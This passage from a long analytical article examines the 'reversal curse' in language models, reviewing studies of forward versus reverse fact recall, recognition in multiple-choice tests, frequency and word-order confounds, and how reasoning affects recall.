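A value this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries, so the order almost certainly matters for this model.

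Two accuracy figures alone are not enough to calculate McNemar's statistic. If the discordant pairs had split 110 to 10, the accuracy gap would still be ten points, but the statistic would be 83, because so few pairs would go against the trend. The published tables give accuracies and significance levels but not the number of discordant pairs.

The test also treats each pair as independent, but pairs that share a famous person with several siblings, or a country with many neighbours, aren't fully independent. With thousands of pairs, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. OLMo2-13B's gap on yes/no questions about borders is 0.9 points, but it passes the strictest threshold because there are 12,718 facts.

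### When both names are common

He and colleagues found no significant difference between the two orders when both entities had more than 100,000 mentions. This held for all four models, all four relations and both prompts. For example, OLMo2-32B accepted 66.6% of marriages in one order and 67.3% in the other.

The result fits the idea that an imbalance in frequency causes the gap, but it may be partly an artefact of how "forward" is defined. When one name is common and the other rare, "forward" can mean that the common name comes first, but when both are common, it only means that the names are in the order Wikidata lists them. Some models may do much better with the more famous spouse first, but the effect would cancel out if Wikidata listed that spouse first half the time.

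Wikidata may also list many of these facts in both directions, which would bring the two accuracies closer. If a list contains both "A is married to B" and "B is married to A", each order counts once as forward and once as backward, so the totals are equal however strongly the model prefers one order. The researchers say that Wikidata typically records only one direction, but their figures suggest otherwise. For siblings in the rarest band, they have 1,707 facts that Wikidata lists with the common name first and 1,711 with the rare name first. OLMo2-32B's yes/no scores on the two sets are within half a point of each other in both orders, so the sets probably contain mostly the same siblings.

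A better test would put the more frequent name first in every pair, remove duplicates, and see whether the gap grows with the ratio of the two counts. For OLMo2-32B, the gap narrows across the three bands, which is some evidence that it would. This evidence doesn't depend on how Wikidata orders its entries.

### Rarity as a rival explanation

He and colleagues conjecture that common names are more often the subjects of sentences and that subjects usually come before objects, so a model would have seen Diego before Raul more often than the reverse. They counted the total mentions of each name, not its position in a sentence or how often any text says that the two men are brothers.

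These results fit just as well with the idea that a rare name is a weak cue. If the question begins with Diego, the model can use everything it has learned about him by the time it reaches Raul, but if it begins with Raul, the model has little relevant information until it reaches Diego's name near the end. This would also produce a gap that narrows as the rarer name becomes more common.

A third possibility is that models are more likely to accept a statement about someone famous. The study used only true statements, so a model that said yes more often when a question began with a familiar name would seem to know more facts in that order. The study also counted a fact as known after a single "yes" in as many as 36 prompts, so a model that said yes at random to 5% of prompts would seem to know 84% of the facts that had all 36 versions. Both orders of a fact got the same number of prompts,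 so repetition can't create a gap between them by itself, but it could magnify a small bias.

Llama and OLMo2-13B probably differ in how readily they say yes. Llama accepted 87% to 89% of twin-town questions about places in the rarest band, while OLMo2-13B accepted 2% to 3%, and their knowledge of twin towns is unlikely to differ that much. Asking about pairs of people who aren't siblings, in both orders, would show how much of the gap comes from this bias.

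### Famous parents and obscure children

If fame or word order causes the gap for celebrities, the gap should reverse when the parent is the famous one. Seo and Lim (2026) tested this in *Distilling Directional Verification* with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 512 facts from Wikidata about children who have an English Wikipedia article, and 1,024 facts about parents who have one but whose child does not.

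The models had to pick a parent's child, or a child's parent, from a list of 64 names. The researchers scored the candidates using two sentences, one that begins with the child ("[child]'s parent is") and one that begins with the parent ("[parent]'s child is"). They measured how probable the second name was after each beginning, averaged this over the four models, and corrected for names that are probable in any context. These are the results for lists with randomly chosen wrong names:

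| Well-known person | Name to find | Sentence begins with child | Sentence begins with parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Child | 87.89% | 73.44% |
| Child | Parent | 86.52% | 75.00% |
| Parent | Child | 81.35% | 85.06% |
| Parent | Parent | 79.98% | 88.18% |

Beginning the sentence with the famous person always works better, whether the task is to find the child or the parent, and this also holds for lists of similar-looking names. Averaged over both tasks and both kinds of list, beginning with the child is 11.8 points better when the child is famous and 6.9 points worse when the parent is. Shared surnames can't explain this, because both differences are larger for families whose surnames differ.

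This rules out one explanation for the original celebrity result, that "child" questions are harder than "parent" questions, but it doesn't separate the effect of order from that of rarity. A famous parent is probably named first more often than an obscure one, and is also a stronger cue. Seo and Lim suggest that text about well-known people tends to make them the subject of the sentence, but they didn't count such sentences either. They also note that the two groups differ in era and in the kinds of names.

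### Counting the statements themselves

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have counted how often an open corpus states the same facts in each order and compared those counts with a model's accuracy in each direction. The central claim about the celebrity result, that "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" appears in text far more often than the reverse, therefore remains untested. The claim is plausible but not obvious, because Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name might appear mostly in obituaries and photo captions that begin with her and then identify her as Cruise's mother.

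Tools exist for counting how often each direction appears in training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an FM-index that can search internet-scale text for an exact string, count its occurrences and retrieve the passages around them. Merullo and colleagues wrote a program that found 10,000 names in about 2 trillion tokens of training data in roughly a day, using 900 processors.

Searching for a few fixed sentences would miss most statements of a fact. An article about Tom Cruise might include the phrase "his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer" several paragraphs after his name, which trains the model to produce her name when his is already in the text. A better method would be to find every mention of the rarer name, retrieve the surrounding passage, and have people or a language model judge whether it states the relation and which person is named first. This takes little work for a name with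 fewer than 1,000 mentions, and a thousand such pairs would require judging at most a million passages.

The search would have to cover more than English, because a statement in one language might help a model answer a question in another. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo could answer some non-English questions about facts that were rare in the question's language, mostly because those facts were common in English.

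### Separating order from rarity

With those counts, a logistic regression could estimate the two effects together. Call the name in the question the cue. For each question, the model would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ log(1 + S) + b₂ log(1 + R) + b₃ log C + b₄ log A + b₅ log D

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. S is the number of statements that put the cue before the answer, and R is the number that put the answer first. C and A are the total mentions of the cue and the answer, and D is the number of documents that contain both.

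If order matters, b₁ should be positive and b₂ close to zero, because only statements in the same order as the question would help. If only rarity matters, b₃ should be positive and b₁ and b₂ about equal. Both could matter, and the regression would then estimate the size of each effect.

A symmetric relation allows a simpler comparison. Suppose the corpus mentions Diego C times and Raul A times, and states that they are brothers S times with Diego first and R times with Raul first. Subtracting the equation for the question that begins with Raul from the one that begins with Diego cancels everything the two questions share, which leaves

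gap = (b₁ − b₂) × log[(1 + S) / (1 + R)] + (b₃ − b₄) × log(C / A)

The first term measures the effect of order, and the second measures the effect of unequal fame. For pairs like the one with the obscure mother, whom half of the statements name first, the first term is zero, so any gap must come from fame or something the equation leaves out. The second term is nearly zero for the famous mother whom text usually names second.

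The main difficulty is that most real pairs probably aren't like this. If famous people nearly always come first, the two terms in the regression rise and fall together, and their effects are hard to separate. With a correlation of 0.9 between the terms, the researchers would need about five times as many facts to estimate each effect as precisely as they could with no correlation. Searching for pairs that break this pattern would work better than sampling at random.

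Even a clear result would be a correlation, because statements in one order may also differ in other ways, such as appearing in more reliable or more widely copied sources. Controlled training on synthetic text, like that of Zhu and colleagues, avoids this problem but shows only that order can cause a gap. How much order contributed to GPT-4's gap depends on how statements are ordered in real text.

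The regression would also test the strong claim, which implies that b₂ is exactly zero. The clearest evidence would come from facts that appear in the corpus many times in one order and never in the other. If the log-probability of the correct reverse answer, relative to equally common wrong names, rose with the number of forward statements, the strong claim would be false for that model. This test needs an especially thorough search of the corpus, because the model may have learned the answer from a single reverse statement that the count missed.

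## Recognising a reversed fact without recalling it

A model that can't name the director of "A Journey Through Time" may still pick Daphne Barrington from a list of four people. To test this in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on the invented celebrities and asked open and multiple-choice questions about them.

### Picking a name from four options

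The researchers trained on the name-first and description-first subsets and left out the people described in both orders. Each multiple-choice question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The wrong options came from the same subset as the right one. In a question about Daphne Barrington's film, for example, all four names had appeared only before their descriptions in training, so the bias towards names that had appeared after a description can't affect the result.

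These are the scores for questions that give a description and ask for the name, averaged over three random seeds for the six smaller models. For open questions, the score is the share of words in the expected answer that appear in the response.

| Model | Trained name first: open | Trained name first: multiple choice | Trained description first: open | Trained description first: multiple choice |
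|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.3% | 64.8% | 93.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama-2 13B | 2.2% | 70.3% | 91.0% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.7% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.3% | 71.2% | 84.6% | 28.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.9% | 72.3% | 93.6% | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6% | 75.4% | 94.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 66.1% | 97.5% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 3.3% | 65.7% | 95.8% | 26.7% |

When training put the name first, the models almost never produced the name but usually recognised it in a list. When training put the description first, they nearly always produced the name but did little better than guessing when they had to pick it from a list. Multiple choice is therefore not just an easier version of the open question. The 70B results also show reverse recall failing in open models well above 13B, although the researchers reused the smaller models' training settings.

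The results were similarly split when questions gave a name and asked for the description. The models chose the right description 62% to 76% of the time for name-first facts and 24% to 28% of the time for description-first facts. So they recognised reversed facts in only one of the two subsets. Fine-tuning had not damaged their general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, since their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most two points.

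### Starting from the name

Lin and colleagues attribute these results to models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts about people. Given a description of the film and four names, a model can recall the description it learned for "Daphne Barrington" and match it to the one given. It can't do this for the composer Uriah Hawthorne, because it learned to go only from his description to his name.

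To test the idea, the researchers prompted four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When the question gave a description and asked for a name, the fact still began with a name 71% to 97% of the time. The original chat models did the same with 149 real celebrities. When asked about Hawthorne's symphony, the fine-tuned Llama-2 13B wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it, then chose Pendleton.

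Writing down a fact did not help the models recognise reversed facts. For name-first facts, it raised Llama-2 13B's accuracy from 67% to 96% when the question gave the name, but lowered accuracy from 70% to 49% when the question gave the description. A likely reason is that the model has to write one of the four names before it has compared them, and then attaches the description to that name.

Models fine-tuned on invented novels showed the same pattern, recognising the facts only if training had put the title before the plot. Replacing the celebrities' names with names about as long as the descriptions did not change the pattern either. Lin and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from pretraining text. In a sample of English Wikipedia, 76.9% of the sentences containing a person's name had a name as the subject. They did not train a model on text with a different proportion of such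 sentences, so the cause remains uncertain.

Recall can also improve without recognition. After blank-filling training, Llama-2 7B scored 92.1% when asked to produce names from descriptions it had seen only in name-first sentences, but picked the right name from four options 55.2% of the time. Its multiple-choice scores on description-first facts stayed at chance.

Lin and colleagues argue from the description-first results that the models must be doing more than picking the option that appeared alongside the description in training. Names and descriptions appear together equally often in both subsets, but the models recognise the pairs in only one of them.

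The same comparison counts against the researchers' conclusion that the models understand that A and B are equivalent. If training on "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" had also stored the link from Hawthorne to the symphony, a model given his name could have named the symphony. The results fit better with the models having only the forward link and being able to use it when a name is in the prompt.

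### 2,150 facts from Wikipedia

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues compared recall with recognition in much stronger models, without fine-tuning them. Their test, WikiProfile, uses 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used web search to discard those with several possible answers.

According to one article, the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Love and Money appears before Paterson in the article, so the answer to the forward question is Paterson and the answer to the reverse question is Love and Money.

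| Task | What the model sees | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article up to the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same text, then a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Forward question, two wordings | The question alone | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, two wordings | The question alone | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice, one version of each forward and reverse question | The question and four options | The same answers |

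Each of 13 models answered every question eight times. A question counted as correct if more than half of the gradable answers were right, and a model counted as recalling a fact in a given direction only if it passed both wordings. The researchers called a fact encoded if the model passed at least one of the two tasks that show the article's text. They compared forward and reverse recall only on encoded facts, so that a gap would not simply reflect facts the model had never learned.

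Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts in reverse. GPT-5, for example, scored 82.9% forward and 74% in reverse when it answered without thinking first. On multiple-choice questions, nine models did better in reverse and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The newest models in the study are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so these results may not hold for later ones.

Restricting the comparison to encoded facts favours the forward direction, because the completion task and the forward question have the same answer. The celebrity test had a similar selection effect, but here it is small for the strongest models. GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts. Even if it could answer the reverse question but not the forward one for the remaining 4.7%, forward recall would still be higher, at about 79% compared with 75%. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they included all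 the facts, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

The published totals also imply how often GPT-5 could answer in each direction:

| GPT-5 without thinking | Approximate share of encoded facts |
|---|---|
| Recalled in both directions | 65% |
| Recalled forward only | 18% |
| Recalled in reverse only | 9% |
| Recalled in neither direction | 8% |

For about one fact in eleven, GPT-5 could answer the forward question but not the reverse one. It failed in both directions, about twice as often in reverse, and the nine-point gap is the net difference.

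### Checking candidates in the forward direction

Calderon and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't know the reverse direction should do badly on reverse questions in any format. Since the models recognise the right answers, the researchers conclude that the association exists in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall it.

A correct multiple-choice answer doesn't show that a model has learned a fact in reverse, because the model can use what it knows in the forward direction. The four options in the example are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that has learned only to go from the band to its bassist can compare how likely Bobby Paterson is to be the bassist of each one. Suppose it gives him a probability of 0.6 for Love and Money and 0.01 for each of the other bands. If the four bands are equally likely beforehand, Bayes'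 rule gives Love and Money a probability of 0.6 / 0.63, or about 95%.

The open reverse question doesn't help in this way, because the model has to start writing the band's name before it has any candidate to check. In the forward multiple-choice question, the band is given and the options are bassists, so the model can use the same link from band to bassist. Forward knowledge alone would therefore produce the pattern in WikiProfile, where models recall facts less well in reverse but recognise them no worse.

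This doesn't explain why nine models did *better* on the reverse versions. Some wrong options may be easier to eliminate. In the example, the question mentions Friends Again as the band the other members had left, which makes it an unlikely answer. Reverse questions also sometimes contain extra details so that only one answer fits.

The fine-tuning results favour the forward-check explanation, because Lin and colleagues controlled the order of every fact and found that recognition depended on that order. But their models were much weaker than GPT-5 and had learned the facts from short, repetitive sentences. GPT-5 may well have stored many Wikipedia facts in both directions, but we can't conclude that from its multiple-choice scores.

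A better test of storage leaves the candidates out of the prompt and compares the probability the model assigns to the right band's name with the probabilities it assigns to similar names. Berglund and colleagues did this with GPT-3 and found that the right name was no more probable than the others. Outside researchers can't run the same test on most commercial models because the providers don't release these probabilities.

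The breakdown for GPT-5 is weaker evidence. If success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other, GPT-5 would recall about 61% of its encoded facts in both directions (0.829 × 0.74). The actual figure is about 65%, so recalling a fact in one direction makes recall in the other only slightly more likely. The link would probably be stronger if a single record served both directions equally well. But the two questions differ in their clues and in how hard their answers are to produce, which would weaken the link even with a single record.

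### Why yes-or-no questions give a different result

The yes-or-no test by He and colleagues also shows the model both names, but OLMo2-32B accepted far more marriages when the common name came first. It may seem odd that order mattered in this test but not in WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions, since a model could check the facts in the forward direction in both.

A yes-or-no question requires the model to judge a pair on its own, while multiple choice only requires it to compare pairs. Suppose a model says yes when its confidence exceeds 50%. With the common name first, its confidence might be 60% for true pairs and 30% for false ones. With the rare name first, it might be 45% and 15%. The model would then accept true pairs only when the common name comes first. In multiple choice it would pick the true pair in either order, because it is still more confident in that pair than in the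 false ones.

WikiProfile limits this kind of bias towards famous names by giving the model similar options to choose from and reordering them so that the right answer appears in each position twice in eight attempts.

The facts also differ, because He and colleagues deliberately paired common names with rare ones and WikiProfile doesn't. WikiProfile's facts cover many kinds of relation, most of which are not symmetric, so "forward" refers to the order in one Wikipedia paragraph, not to which name is more common. Testing the same models in both formats, with the same pairs and with false pairs included, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the format.

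### Thinking before answering

Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. With this turned on, GPT-5's recall rose by 12 points on forward questions and 19 on reverse questions, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Reasoning narrowed the gap in nine of the 13 models. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already had no reverse disadvantage, and Gemma 3 models.

Without thinking, GPT-5 failed on 17.1% of encoded facts in the forward direction and 26% in reverse. Thinking recovered about 70% of the forward failures and 73% of the reverse ones. The gap shrank mainly because there were more reverse failures to recover, so the larger gain in reverse doesn't mean that thinking is especially good at reversing facts.

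Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking helps a model find facts it has already stored. They reject the idea that it merely produces more varied guesses, because models trained to think also gave right answers more consistently. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that these models had failed to recall, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

These findings are equally consistent with a model that generates candidates and checks each one. The researchers measure encoding with a forward task, asking for the entity that comes second in the article. A model that generates Love and Money as a candidate can confirm it only if it can recall Bobby Paterson from the band's name, so generating and checking would also work best on encoded facts. The answers would be consistent too, as long as the model usually generated the right candidate.

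Gekhman, a member of the same team, led *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of why thinking helps with simple factual questions. The models' reasoning often listed candidate answers and related facts, but some of the benefit didn't depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

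The meaningless text never recovered the full benefit of real reasoning. With thinking turned off, giving the model a short list of facts from its own reasoning recovered most of the gain in how often at least one of many attempts was right. Gekhman and colleagues removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but the answer's name could still appear elsewhere in the list. The result supports the idea that related facts help recall, but does not rule out that the list supplied a candidate answer. The questions were also not matched forward and reverse pairs, so it is unclear whether the two directions benefit in the same way.

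The best evidence that models can answer reversed questions by checking candidates comes from invented facts, whose order in training is known. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about what it had learned, using examples that propose and verify answers. When tested on the invented celebrities, the model suggested people from its training data and checked the facts it had learned about each. It did better than after plain fine-tuning but worse than with the facts in the prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues call strict reversal a "persistent challenge" even with reasoning.

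A thinking model has to come up with the right candidate before it can check it. A question about a Scottish band of the 1980s narrows the candidates, whereas the title of an invented film gives almost no clue that its director is Daphne Barrington. This may be why thinking seems to help more with Wikipedia facts than with invented ones. As Jeon and colleagues point out, a chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model can retrieve a forward fact from its weights when the question is reversed.

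### How GPT-5 can reach 74% in reverse

GPT-5 recalled facts in reverse without thinking, whereas the models in the fine-tuning tests recalled almost none. Those tests used invented facts, which made it possible to control every text the models saw about them. WikiProfile controls only the questions, so GPT-5 may have seen the facts stated in both directions during training.

WikiProfile labels a question "reverse" based on the order in a single Wikipedia paragraph, but other pages may state the same fact the other way round. A history of the Boardwalk club in Manchester, for instance, might mention the club and then say that Oasis played their first gig there. Suppose GPT-5's training text stated 74% of the facts often enough in both orders and the rest only in the forward order. The model could then score 74% in reverse even if learning a fact in one order did not help it recall the fact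 in the other. GPT-5 also recalled 9% of the facts only in reverse, which suggests that the order in one paragraph is a poor guide to the order in the training text.

The extra details in some reverse questions give a model another way to reach the answer. Several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so one question asks which film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* premiered there. A model that has read "Paola Cortellesi directed *There's Still Tomorrow*" can answer from the director's name, even if it has never linked the festival to the film. There are no other facts about the invented celebrities that could help in this way.

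According to *RECALL* (2025), repeated phrases in pretraining text may give a model another way to get from later text to earlier text. If a phrase occurs near both the beginning and the end of a text, the model can go forward from a late line to the phrase, then from the phrase to an early line that follows its first occurrence. Each step follows the order of the training text, as when GPT-4 used verse numbers to find the preceding Bible verse.

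If GPT-5 can recall facts in reverse because of these other texts and clues, it should do worst in reverse on facts that few pages mention. WikiProfile provides some evidence that rare facts are harder to recall in general. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second, where recall meant answering all four forward and reverse questions correctly. Calderon and colleagues report the effects of popularity and direction separately, but comparing forward and reverse recall within each group of pages would show whether the gap widens as facts become rarer.
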